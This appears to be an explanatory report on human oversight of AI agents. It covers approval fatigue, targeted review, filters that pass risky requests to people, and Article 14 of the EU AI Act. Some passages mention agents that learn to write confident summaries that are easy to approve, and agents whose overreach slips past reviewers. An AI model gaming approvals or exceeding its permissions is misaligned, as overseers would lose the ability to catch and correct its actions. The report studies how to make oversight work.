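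This depends heavily on the owner noticing errors in time. If the owner notices only half of them in time, the average loss is $510 and checking is worthwhile again. Auto mode lets the agent edit project files without review because version control keeps earlier copies, so users can inspect and undo the edits. But as *From Delegation to Action Approval* points out, an agent's actions can have effects that never appear in the finished code. For example, restoring an old file doesn't undo a sent email or a leaked password.

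### Whether approving everything wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who use agents have to approve the agent's steps while doing their own work. As requests accumulate, they rely on quick impressions, such as whether a plan sounds fluent. They also lose the skill they need to judge the agent's work because they do less of that work themselves. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would weaken scrutiny further.

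Most of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI to do their work, not people whose job is to check the AI. Checking doesn't always erode skill. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed more silent defects after they saw which of their earlier solutions had failed. Poor feedback may therefore be a larger part of the problem than oversight itself. The training loop is plausible because users tend to prefer agreeable answers, but Mitchell and colleagues don't demonstrate it in an agent.

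They recommend combining several measures, including forcing steps, planted errors and regular practice without AI. They also want employers to reward careful review instead of output, and to choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. Some of their proposals involve tracking how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the agent. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behavior just to score well. For example, a reviewer who knows that fast approvals look bad could wait before clicking.

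They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan while it unfolds. Some people expect better explanations to solve the problem, but they reply that explanations help only if users have the attention and skill to use them.

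The opposing view is that asking people to approve every action wastes attention they need for the few risky ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* accepts that adding the same friction everywhere is simple to administer, but argues for adding it only where people rely on the agent too much. The two sides partly agree, since Mitchell and colleagues also want limits within which the agent can act without approval, so that people can concentrate on the decisions that need them.

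Reviewing fewer requests doesn't guarantee better decisions. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed only the actions that a model passed to them spent longer on each one than people who reviewed everything, but they blocked no more of the overreach. A good filter could still help when bad actions are rare. If Anthropic's fast check screened 1,000 requests of which 10 were bad, it would pass about 93 to a person, including nine of the bad ones, and let the tenth through without review. About one in ten of the requests the person saw would then be bad, instead of one in 100, so they might search more carefully.

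### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current rule on human oversight, which covers only high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people in charge must be able to:

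- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rule to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published only one of the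 standards, on quality management.

Many agents will fall outside the rule. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but do not list coding agents as high-risk. They also note that the Act doesn't define "agent", and that as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, so it allows the targeted approvals that critics of blanket review prefer. Its strictest requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border control.

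The requirement to keep overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself. The students in the spacecraft simulation knew that their aid could fail, and 80% of those who had only been warned still overlooked its first miss. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a hiring agent has a stop button and that its users have read a warning. To find out whether those users catch the agent's mistakes, someone would have to plant known errors among its recommendations and count how many the users miss.
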